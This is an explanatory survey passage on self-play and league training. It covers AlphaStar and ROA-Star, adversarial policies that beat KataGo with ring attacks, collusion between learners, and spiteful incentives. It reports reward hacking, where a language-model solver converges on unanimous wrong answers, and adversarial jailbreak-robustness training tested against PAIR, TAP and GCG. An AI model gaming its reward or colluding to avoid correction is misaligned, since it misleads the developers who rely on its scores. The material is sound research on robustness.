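ROA-Star's second change is to the agent itself, which gets a network that predicts what the opponent is building out of sight and a reward when scouting improves the prediction. Making this change to a copy of AlphaStar raised its win rates against four fixed strategies by 6, 6, 10 and 30 percentage points. An agent that knows more about its opponent can choose a suitable reply during the game instead of committing to one plan and hoping the opponent hasn't chosen the counter.

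Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and their copy of AlphaStar for ten days on the same hardware, then had the final main agents play every stored player from both leagues.

| | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest win rate against any player | 1% | 44% |
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

The lowest win rates differ much more than the average win rates. The copy won most of its games but had at least one opponent that it almost never beat.

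These figures can't be applied directly to the original AlphaStar, because the copy trained on one map with one race, and in ten days its main agent received about 5% as many training steps as DeepMind's. The table doesn't separate the two changes, but five-day tests show that each helped on its own. In the same tests, assigning strategies to the exploiters at random made the main agent more robust, and choosing strategies by the main agent's record with each worked better still.

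The TStarBot-X and ROA-Star results suggest that an exploiter is useful only while it can still win. AlphaStar had enough hardware that its exploiters could restart from human play and catch up within a day, for at least part of the run. Exploiters in smaller leagues needed a better starting point or a narrower task.

### Leagues after StarCraft

The computation needed to train a league has limited its use. Zhang and colleagues note that AlphaStar's three kinds of agent greatly increase this computation. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) keeps the same roles but aims to train the main exploiters with less data.

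Recent systems often take single parts of the league, as *FootsiesGym* and *Alpha-Kitten* do with PFSP.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trains against a fixed-size league of strong agents with Elo ratings, earlier versions of itself, and deliberately flawed players written by hand to imitate common human styles. The flawed players give the agent practice in recognising an opponent's mistakes and winning more from them, whereas AlphaStar's exploiters were meant to expose the main agent's own mistakes.

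Self-play is also still used for StarCraft. *Pluto*, a program for the older game StarCraft: Brood War, uses one neural network to play all three races, with no scripted moves. Its developers trained it by self-play and have released a test version.

### Playing the same opponent twenty times

ROA-Star underwent the test that AlphaStar lacked. After the agent had trained for 50 days, three professional players each played 20 games against it, in two sessions a week apart. They could watch recordings of their games during the breaks and were encouraged to try different strategies. ROA-Star won 12–8 against one player and tied 10–10 with the other two.

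Huang and colleagues conclude that the professionals didn't find a strategy that could continually beat ROA-Star, but they also report that it led all three players at first and that its win rate fell as they learned more about it. In the two series that ended 10–10, it must therefore have lost more games than it won after its lead peaked. Those two players had caught up by the twentieth game, though they hadn't found a certain win.

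A similar test in Stratego had a very different result. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues trained the program, Ataraxos (*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, 2025). AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* records a 20-game series against a four-time world champion, who knew the program's strategy would not change and could look for weaknesses from one game to the next. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

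Ataraxos relied on regularised self-play and on searching ahead during the game. AlphaStar did not search, and its developers considered search difficult to apply to StarCraft because searching requires an accurate model of a game with hidden information. Stratego also hides information, but its players take turns and have far fewer possible moves. The result shows that an agent can withstand repeated play by an expert without AlphaStar's kind of league, but because of these differences it doesn't show that StarCraft agents could do without exploiters.

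## Strong agents that lose to unfamiliar opponents

A relative reward measures *strength*, meaning how well an agent does on average against the opponents it trains with. *Robustness* is how well it does against its hardest opponent, which may be one it has never met. Suppose three agents train against X, Y and Z, then face a new opponent, W. The table shows how often each agent wins.

| Agent | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Against W | Average | Lowest |
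|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 90% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 67.5% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 65% | 55% | 60% | 55% |

A has the best average, even with W included, but the worst minimum. Training doesn't correct this weakness because W never appears in it. A never learned to beat W, so the weakness isn't a case of forgetting. An agent trained to beat one particular victim, as W beats A, is called an *adversarial policy*.

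### Winning without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained for at least 680 million time steps. They froze each robot and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning.

In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The normal blocker won 47% of the time. The attacker, playing as the blocker, won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact between them.

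To check that the attacker was confusing the runner rather than obstructing it, the team hid the attacker's position from the runner. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the attacker but lost 78% against the normal blocker, more than before.

Opponents that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games in this contest and in sumo, so unfamiliar behavior alone wasn't enough to win. In sumo, a fall loses the bout, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of bouts, less often than normal opponents did.

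Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the attacker lost its skill against the normal blocker, while one retrained against both kept most of it. Gleave and colleagues then used the same method to train new attackers against the retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner.

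These robots were clumsy compared with people, so their weakness might have disappeared with more skill. Go provided a way to find out.

### Training an attacker for KataGo

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked it. It learns and searches ahead much as AlphaZero does. Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays better than any human once it searches more than about 128 positions a move. They trained their attacker as follows:

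1. A new network with random parameters played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so it didn't imitate KataGo.
2. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but couldn't inspect its parameters.
3. To avoid losing every game, the attacker started against an early version of KataGo that didn't search. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a later version, and eventually to the latest version with more and more search.

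Training the first attacker took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. In these games, KataGo estimated with high confidence that it was far ahead and passed its turn. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules KataGo used, much of its apparent territory didn't count because the attacker still had stones there.

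Wang and colleagues responded by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against this protected version, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training, and produced an attacker that used a completely different method.

### Capturing a ring of stones

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

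The attack also worked on KataGo without the rule about passing:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 50 games, the last two figures could be off by more than ten percentage points. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defence.

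More search helps KataGo avoid the trap. Wang and colleagues took ten games it had lost and returned to the last position from which it could still have won. KataGo chose the wrong move in all ten when it searched 1,600 positions, but the right move in eight when it searched 500,000. Attackers can partly offset this by setting deeper traps. When a more fully trained attacker beat KataGo searching 10 million positions, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the decisive mistake, compared with 6.4 moves in the games with less search.

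The attacker beats KataGo but is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, so the results form a cycle that includes one of the strongest players in existence. A very strong player can therefore lose to a weak one that has the right trick. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture, which suggests that cycles shrink at high levels of skill, may still hold among players who are all strong.

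Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which even the best humans almost never beat, had the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, even though it was still predicting their moves as if they were KataGo.

Humans could use the method more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS server, without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

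### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One of their standards is *human robustness*, which a program fails if a person of ordinary skill could take over at some point in a game and reliably get a substantially better result. They also measured how much computation a successful attacker needs and how much extra search helps the program resist.

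KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already introduced the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions with a ring attack under way, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network that searched only 32 positions a move. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network, even when the network searched 4,096 positions a move.

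Tseng and colleagues attacked later networks that had trained for longer. Against the network from December 2023, they found another ring attack and a new "gift" attack. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move. Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. The May 2024 network reduced the attacks' win rates to 3% and 0%, but a newly trained ring attacker beat it.

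The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker in 18% of games and against itself in the rest, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. This resembles a small league with one main agent and one exploiter.

For the third defence, the team replaced KataGo's *convolutional network*, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it from scratch by self-play and estimate that it reached the level of top humans when it searched 32,768 positions a move.

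| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring and gift positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring and gift positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
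| Nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is high mainly because the attacker had already trained against KataGo, while the transformer had received little training. The attacker's extra training against the transformer took about 70% as much computation as training the transformer did.

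The nine rounds gave partial protection. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% at 512 positions to 4% at 4,096, whereas the original attack had remained effective at much higher levels of search. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo in ordinary play, since the initial, undefended version won 66% of its games against the final one.

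No defended program met the human standard. An amateur can stop these ring attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring before losing the ring. People can also carry out several of the new attacks, though with more difficulty. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a win by Pelrine over the December 2023 network, but KataGo played that game without looking ahead.

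### Humans against Go programs in 2026

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026), Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't think during Shin's turns. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points, using an opening that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up.

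Shin, the world's best player, won by playing well, so the match is evidence about KataGo's strength, not its robustness. The handicaps show how much strength and robustness can differ. Shin received two stones and lost one game in three, while Pelrine had given an earlier KataGo bot nine stones and won.

In August 2026, the former world champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that humans can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. He described messy moves that draw the program along until its position collapses, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). A livestream remark is weaker evidence than a recorded match, but it suggests that top players don't consider the problem fixed.

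### The network, self-play or rare positions

Wu initially suspected that KataGo's error came from a combination of convolutional networks and scarce data. In the online discussion *Go has been un-solved*, Wu suggests that the network counts the empty points next to a group by passing totals from stone to stone. This works for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the totals can keep circulating, so the network counts the same points repeatedly and evaluates the group as safe. In support, Wu reports that editing the position to break the ring removes the error, even when the inner group is still surrounded.

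The defence results are evidence against convolution being the main cause, since the vision transformer also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. The gift attack involves no ring, so faulty counting around rings can't explain it.

Another participant in the discussion proposed that the network and the training could both be at fault. On this view, KataGo can't recognise rings in general, so it learns to avoid them in one corner of the board, then forgets this when the attacker moves to another corner. The nine-round experiment didn't show this kind of cycling. With at least modest search, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers as well as the latest one. But its training data still included games from every previous round, so it had little chance to forget.

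With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An agent has little reason to explore against an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way, so a faulty way of judging groups can survive. The reward also does little to correct this fault. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. If KataGo lost all of those games instead of half, its overall win rate would fall by less than 0.05 percentage points.

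KataGo still lost to new variations after nine rounds of playing against attackers, which suggests that lack of exposure wasn't the whole problem. Those attackers all descended from one original, so a more varied population might work better. Tseng and colleagues suggest policy-space response oracles or DeepNash's method, but they didn't test either. Every program they attacked had learned by self-play, so their experiments can't show whether another training method would have avoided the weakness.

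Later, in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu put more weight on the network's failure to generalise. Fights involving rings take an enormous number of forms, depending on the size of the ring, the group inside it and the stones around it. Self-play covers ordinary fights fairly well, but what the network learns from them doesn't carry over to rings. Each attacker finds one or two of the many gaps and gets no extra reward for finding others.

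Wu explains the gift attack similarly. The shape it uses is common and usually harmless, and the rule against repetition almost never matters. KataGo's predictions for these positions didn't change when Wu changed the rule.

This account fits the defence results best because it explains why KataGo quickly learns to stop a fixed attack but loses to the next variation, and why both types of network fail. But rarity can't be the only cause. People rarely see large rings either, yet Tseng and colleagues note that a person who knows how to beat one ring attack would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

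Similar weaknesses appear outside Go. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a search for them in TiZero, an agent that plays simulated football. The search program changed the positions of the ball and players and kept the situations in which TiZero did worst relative to a reference policy. It repeated this for 160 areas of the pitch. One of the failures it found involved the offside rule.

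Language models have the same problem with prompts designed to make them answer harmful requests. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a defending model in a game against an attacking model, then tested the finished defender against methods that adapt their prompts to it. Compared with the original model, the success rate fell from 45% to 7% for PAIR and from 49% to 10% for TAP, both of which write readable prompts. GCG, whose prompts needn't be readable, still succeeded 25% of the time, down from 62%.

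The defence therefore worked best against readable prompts, its main target. The attacking model from training succeeded 11% of the time, but KataGo also learned to beat the attackers it trained against. Training a new attacking model against the finished defender would match the Go experiments more closely.

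## Collusion between competing learners

Competing learners can stop improving even though neither dominates the other. *Collusion* is a stable arrangement in which both score acceptably and neither has to get better. It requires no intent or communication, because training reinforces behavior that scores well. If each agent's behavior protects the other's score, both behaviors persist.

Collusion is harder to notice than disengagement or cycling because win rates stay near 50% and strategies stop changing, as they would between two perfect players.

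Economists say sellers collude when they keep prices high together, and learning programs can do this too. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) found an equilibrium between programs using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, that sustained collusion at around 40% on the paper's scale. Colluding sellers profit at their customers' expense, but learners that collude in a game only avoid correction, which leaves the developer with weak players.

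### The meta-game of learning

*Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) describes training as a second game, the *meta-game of learning*, played on top of the one the agents are learning. The teacher's goal in this second game is to expose and correct the student's weaknesses, while the student's goal is to avoid further correction.

These goals describe what training rewards. In Pollack and Blair's backgammon program, the student is the current champion and the teacher is a slightly altered challenger. If the challenger wins, the program changes the champion. Any feature that stops challengers from winning therefore tends to survive, whether it improves the champion's play or only keeps games away from its weak spots. The designer wants a player that does well against opponents outside the training run, but the meta-game doesn't measure that.

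If the teacher's reward rises and falls with the student's, the teacher does best by asking easy questions, but if the two rewards are opposed, the questions may be too hard to learn from. Self-play keeps the difficulty about right because the two sides are equally skilled, but they can still settle into an equilibrium in which neither is corrected, which Pollack and Blair call a *mediocre stable state*. In their human example, students reward a teacher with good evaluations for not asking harder questions.

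In *Co-evolutionary Learning*, Sklar, Blair and Pollack (1998) warned that the wrong rewards could also lead software tutors for arithmetic to ask questions that are too easy or too hard.

Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack also wrote about mediocre stable states in 1998. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) summarises the difficulty they identified as avoiding both the collapse of one side and an equilibrium in which both sides stop innovating. Suppose one agent writes a sequence of zeros and ones and another predicts each digit. If both earn points for correct predictions, the writer can write all zeros, and both can get full marks. If the writer instead earns points for wrong predictions, it can write random digits, and no predictor can get more than half of them right on average. In either case, neither agent has a reason to learn anything more complicated.

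Ficici and Pollack's third population, described earlier as a remedy for disengagement, also helps against collusion. The writer then has to produce digits that one population can predict but the other can't, so neither constant nor random digits work. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* also cites a 2019 study by Moran and Pollack, in which mixing cooperation with competition led to greater growth in complexity.

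### Draws, narrow play and traded wins

In *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment*, Blair and Pollack give two main examples of collusion. The players may repeatedly draw with each other, or they may keep playing the same kinds of games and never learn the parts of the game where a human could beat them.

Suppose two learners, A and B, have mostly practised defence. If one attacks while the other defends, the attacker wins 10% of games, loses 30% and draws the rest, for an average score of −0.2. If both attack, each wins as often as it loses. The table gives A's average score, then B's.

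| | B plays for a draw | B plays to win |
|---|---|---|
| A plays for a draw | 0, 0 | +0.2, −0.2 |
| A plays to win | −0.2, +0.2 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A scores 0.2 more by playing for a draw, and the same is true for B. The designer would prefer both to attack, because they would then learn a part of the game they don't know, but neither scores more when both attack than when both play for a draw. Attacking might become the better choice with enough practice, but training discourages the early attempts, so the learners never get that practice. Playing for a draw is an equilibrium for players with these skills, though not necessarily in the full game.

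Frequent draws don't prove collusion, since two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. When draws became more common in SPIRAL's language-model games, the model could have been getting better or settling into safe play. Games against outside opponents can help distinguish the two.

Blair and Pollack explain narrow play by dividing a game's positions into two regions, X and Y. An agent that is good at X gains by steering games there, and when most of its games go there, it gains by getting better at X. To break out of this cycle, the agent has to start steering games into Y and get better at Y at the same time. Steering into Y without practice gains it nothing, while practising Y at the expense of X makes it play worse in the positions it still meets.

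B can break this loop by also becoming good at X, because A then gains less by steering games there. But B then has its own reason to steer towards X, and the loop can start again with both players in it. Blair and Pollack see fitness sharing and the hall of fame as ways to remove opportunities for such loops, because they bring in opponents that play differently.

Players can also trade easy wins. Each makes bad early moves in alternate games, so both win half the time without learning to beat a serious opponent.

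Funes, Sklar and colleagues (1997), in *The Internet as a Virtual Ecology*, observed collusion in Tron, a video game in which two motorcycles leave walls behind them and the first to hit a wall loses. In most of their early self-play runs, both players learned to drive in the tightest possible spirals, far from each other, so each survived for a long time without having to deal with the other.

To address this, they added human opponents by putting the game on the internet, where a population of 100 programs played visitors. After each generation, ten new programs replaced the ten worst. The new programs came from a second population, which trained against both its own members and programs that had done well against humans.

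Over about 22,500 games in two months, the programs' win rate rose from roughly 28% to 35%. Visitors also improved with practice, and the programs won 67% of visitors' first games but only 44% of their tenth games. If only each visitor's first ten games are counted, the programs' win rate rose from about 40% to nearly 64%. Funes and colleagues had replaced the simple neural networks of the earlier runs with small evolved programs, so the improvement can't be credited to human opponents alone.

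### Why backgammon may resist collusion

Self-play had worked unusually well in backgammon, where Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon reached a world-class level. Pollack and Blair suspected that the game deserved more of the credit than the learning algorithm. They tested this with *hill-climbing*, one of the simplest learning methods, which makes small random changes and keeps those that help. Their neural network had 3,980 parameters, all set to zero at the start. In each generation, the program did the following:

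1. It made a challenger by adding small random changes to the champion's parameters.
2. It had the two play pairs of games with the same dice rolls, swapping sides for the second game.
3. If the challenger won at least three games out of four, it moved the champion's parameters 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

An earlier version replaced the champion completely, so a weak challenger could take over after a few lucky rolls. To reduce the effect of luck further, Pollack and Blair required five wins out of six after 10,000 generations and seven out of eight after 70,000.

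After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a fairly good program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. The best player from any run won about 45%. But when Pollack and Blair repeated the first run ten times with the same settings, only one run produced a competitive player. In the others, they had apparently made the test stricter before challengers were winning often enough. They then tightened the test only when challengers succeeded more than 15% of the time, and all ten new runs produced competitive players. So the result depended on careful settings as well as on the game.

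They also trained players against fixed networks saved from the first run. Over four runs each, players that trained against their own current champion did better on average than those that trained against any of three fixed opponents. This supports training against opponents at the learner's own level, but it doesn't test for collusion.

Pollack and Blair argue that backgammon blocks each kind of collusion. Draws are impossible. The dice keep taking players into different positions, so they can't easily restrict themselves to one kind of game. A player also can't reliably lose on purpose by making bad early moves, because the dice may reverse the result.

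To measure how often such reversals were possible, they had their final network play itself and collected 100 positions for each move number. They then played each position to the end 200 times with different dice rolls. As long as the two sides' pieces could still get in each other's way, a player's chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%. In Monopoly, which also uses dice, an early lead tends to grow, so adding randomness to a game doesn't necessarily prevent collusion.

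This explanation is still a hypothesis, because Pollack and Blair didn't compare backgammon with a version that had no dice or allowed draws. Blair and Pollack point out that co-evolution also worked for Karl Sims's simulated creatures, which compete for a cube. A creature that can handle the cube only on the left side of the arena can extend this skill to the rest in small steps, so there is no natural boundary at which two creatures could both stop.

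### Tesauro's reply

Pollack and Blair believed their players were about as good as Tesauro's networks from 1992. Tesauro (1998) tested this in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* by having the old networks play 10,000 games each against Pubeval. The network with the same number of hidden units as Pollack and Blair's won 55.7%, and even one with half as many won 50.7%. Tesauro estimated that the gap between 56% and the 40–45% won by Pollack and Blair's players corresponds to 400 to 550 points in human tournament ratings, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

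Tesauro also repeated the hill-climbing experiment and reached 41% at best. The network stopped improving while its parameters were still very small. A network with such small parameters behaves like a linear formula, which adds up separate features of a position and can't represent how they interact. Tesauro suggested that hill-climbing had failed to learn these interactions, perhaps because random changes to thousands of parameters rarely find them.

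The reply refutes the claim that the two methods reached similar levels, so the learning algorithm mattered a lot. It weakens the claim about collusion less, since TD-Gammon also learned backgammon by self-play without getting stuck early. But it gives a different reason for the plateau in Pollack and Blair's runs. Players can plateau at a mediocre level because their learning method is too weak, even if they aren't colluding.

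### Bonuses that both teams can earn

Adding rewards for intermediate events can create an opportunity for collusion. A game of Dota 2 can last most of an hour, so OpenAI Five's developers rewarded agents for things like gaining gold and destroying towers, as well as for winning. *Dota Reward Function* (dfarhi, 2018) lists a reward of 0.006 for each unit of gold and 10 for winning, so before any adjustments, about 1,700 units of gold were worth as much to an agent as a win. Both teams could have increased their reward by collecting gold for as long as possible instead of trying to finish the game.

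To prevent this, the developers subtracted the enemy team's mean reward from each agent's own. Suppose Red and Blue have two agents each:

| | Red 1 | Red 2 | Blue 1 | Blue 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonuses earned | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Enemy team's mean | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | |
| Reward after subtraction | 4 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Reward if everyone earns 5 more | 4 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

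If each of the four agents collects 5 more points of gold bonuses, each team's mean rises by 5, so nobody's reward changes. The rewards add up to zero because the teams are the same size. They still do after two later adjustments, because one shares rewards among teammates without changing the team's total, and the other multiplies everyone's rewards by the same factor, which depends on how much time has passed.

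The subtraction also saves the designer some work. When one team destroys a tower, it gains a reward and the other team loses the same amount, so an agent benefits from saving a tower without a separate reward for defending it.

*Dota Reward Function* explains the purpose of the correction but doesn't compare training with and without it. The correction also doesn't rule out every kind of collusion. Two teams that both avoid the same part of the game still split the wins evenly, and neither has to learn that part. With three or more competitors, two can also cooperate against the rest, even if the rewards add up to zero.

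### Sacrificing one entry to lift another

Collusion for rank is a separate case because some participants do badly. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual scores, each gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

In a 2004 tournament of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a team from the University of Southampton entered a large group of programs that could recognise each other by their opening moves. When two of them met, one would cooperate for the rest of the match while the other defected. The favoured programs took the top three places, and many of those that had cooperated with them finished near the bottom.

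If we ignore the opening moves, two teammates that always cooperate over 200 rounds score 600 points each, or 1,200 together. If one sacrifices itself, they score 1,000 and 0, so the team loses 200 points in total but its best entry gains 400. Rewarding the team for its total score would therefore discourage the sacrifice, while a prize for first place encourages it.

The Southampton programs followed a plan that people had written. In a training population, selection would normally remove an agent that kept sacrificing itself. The behaviour could survive if a single policy played both roles, for example by letting whichever copy moved first win. Copying the winner would then also copy the behaviour of losing when it moved second. Tournament organisers can limit how many programs each team enters, or ignore matches between teammates.

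### Consistent but wrong answers

In proposer-solver training, both roles can earn reward for a wrong answer. In R-Zero, for example, the solver trains on its most common answer. Suppose a solver gives 16 answers to a question, of which 12 are the same wrong answer and 4 are correct. If each answer's reward is the share of answers that match it, each wrong answer receives 0.75 and each correct one 0.25. GRPO turns these into advantages of +0.58 and −1.73, so training pushes the solver further towards the wrong answer. Once all 16 agree, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero.

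Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, published in May, tested whether better rewards or better control over the training questions would prevent this. One small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, played both roles. As proposer, it wrote a short Python program and an input, and as solver it predicted the output. They varied three things:

- *The filter.* When it was on, a program entered training only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. When it was off, any readable program could enter.
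- *The solver's reward*, which was either for matching the program's true output or for agreeing with the solver's other answers.
- *The proposer's reward*, which was the share of the solver's attempts that failed. The program judged failure against either the true output or the output that the proposer claimed.

They repeated the experiment with a programming language of only 15 operations, in which an accepted program always outputs exactly one whole number. The table shows the solver's accuracy on test questions.

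| Filter | Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | Correctness | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | Correctness | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | Correctness | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |
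| Untrained model | | | about 14% | about 53% |

Training was stable under every reward tested when the filter was on. Without the filter, no reward prevented collapse in Python, but in the tiny language, solvers rewarded for correctness stayed near their starting level. The broader claim that no reward is enough on its own therefore holds only where programs can have unpredictable outputs.

The Python runs failed in two ways. Solvers rewarded for agreement converged on the same wrong answers. Within about 200 steps, their average reward was close to 1 and their accuracy was close to 0. Solvers rewarded for correctness received programs whose output depended on details such as the order in which Python happened to store the items in a set. They couldn't predict such outputs, so they learned nothing useful from the reward.

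In Python, when the solver was rewarded for agreement, it collapsed faster if the proposer had access to the true outputs than if the proposer relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues suggest that the proposer with access wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converged more easily. In the tiny language, though, the solver ended up more accurate with this proposer, at 38% compared with 18%.

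### How strict the filter has to be

Pu and colleagues then let through a fraction of the rejected programs, using the Python setup in which neither role's reward depended on the true output. When 5% got through, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test questions fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% got through, but it was 0.4% when 40% did.

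A developer could easily miss this collapse, because at the 40% setting the average over a broader set of tests was still 32.9%, slightly above its starting 31.3%. Comparing rewards with true answers on a sample of training questions would have given a much earlier warning.

Loosening the filter partway through training didn't help either. In one run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then let through 5% of the programs it would have rejected. By step 500, test accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for a run that kept the filter strict.

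The strict filter kept training stable, but late in training it admitted less than 1% of the proposer's questions to the pool. The model stopped improving once the solver had exhausted the useful questions already there. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding questions from outside.

### Collusion or reward hacking

Pu and colleagues call the agreement on wrong answers *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward without doing what the designer intended. It also partly fits the definition of collusion. If the solver gives the same wrong answer every time and the proposer is judged by the true output, both get the maximum reward, the solver for agreement and the proposer because every attempt failed. Neither can increase its reward by changing its behavior, although the rewards were meant to make them compete.

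The word "collusion" is also misleading because one model plays both roles, so there are no separate learners to reach an arrangement. A solver rewarded for agreement could become unanimous and wrong even on a fixed list of questions, with no proposer. "Reward hacking" therefore describes the solver's behaviour better, and "collusion" fits only where the proposer's reward helps to sustain that behaviour. "Collusion" doesn't fit the Python runs in which the solver was rewarded for correctness, because that solver scored badly.

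The proposer's reward can also discourage such an arrangement. R-Zero's solver can learn wrong answers, but its proposer gets no reward for questions on which all the solver's answers agree.

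## Incentives to harm rivals

Colluding agents protect each other's scores, but a relative reward can also pay an agent to lower them. The word "spite" can mean three things:

- *Spiteful behaviour* is harming another agent at no gain, or at a cost, to one's own absolute result, meaning one's own points before any comparison.
- A *spiteful incentive* is a reward rule that pays for such behaviour.
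- A *spiteful preference* is valuing the harm for itself.

Suppose a teacher gives a top grade only to the best student in the class. A student who hides a library book from the others after finishing with it is responding to a spiteful incentive, and may bear them no ill will. If the teacher instead grades everyone against a fixed standard, hiding the book gains the student nothing, so a spiteful preference is a more likely explanation.

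### When harm pays

Suppose an agent's reward is its own score minus the mean score of the n − 1 other players. The agent can lower one rival's score by h at a cost of c to its own. Its own score falls by c and the mean of the others falls by h/(n − 1), so

change in reward = h/(n − 1) − c

The attack pays whenever h/(n − 1) is greater than c. For an attack that costs the rival 100 points, the break-even cost is:

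| Players | Points the agent can give up before the attack stops paying |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 11 | 10 |
| 101 | 1 |

In a game with 11 players, an attack that takes 5 points from the attacker and 100 from the victim raises the attacker's reward by 5 and lowers the victim's by 99.5. Each of the nine bystanders gains 10.5 because two of its rivals have lost points. Bystanders gain more than the attacker, so each agent does best when another agent attacks a third. The rewards still add up to zero, although the players have lost 105 points in total.

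When a player's reward is its own score minus its rivals' mean score, a larger group weakens the incentive to harm a single rival, but not the incentive to harm all of them at once. An action that takes h points from every rival lowers their mean by h. If the action also lowers the player's own score by c, it increases the player's reward whenever h is greater than c, however many players there are.

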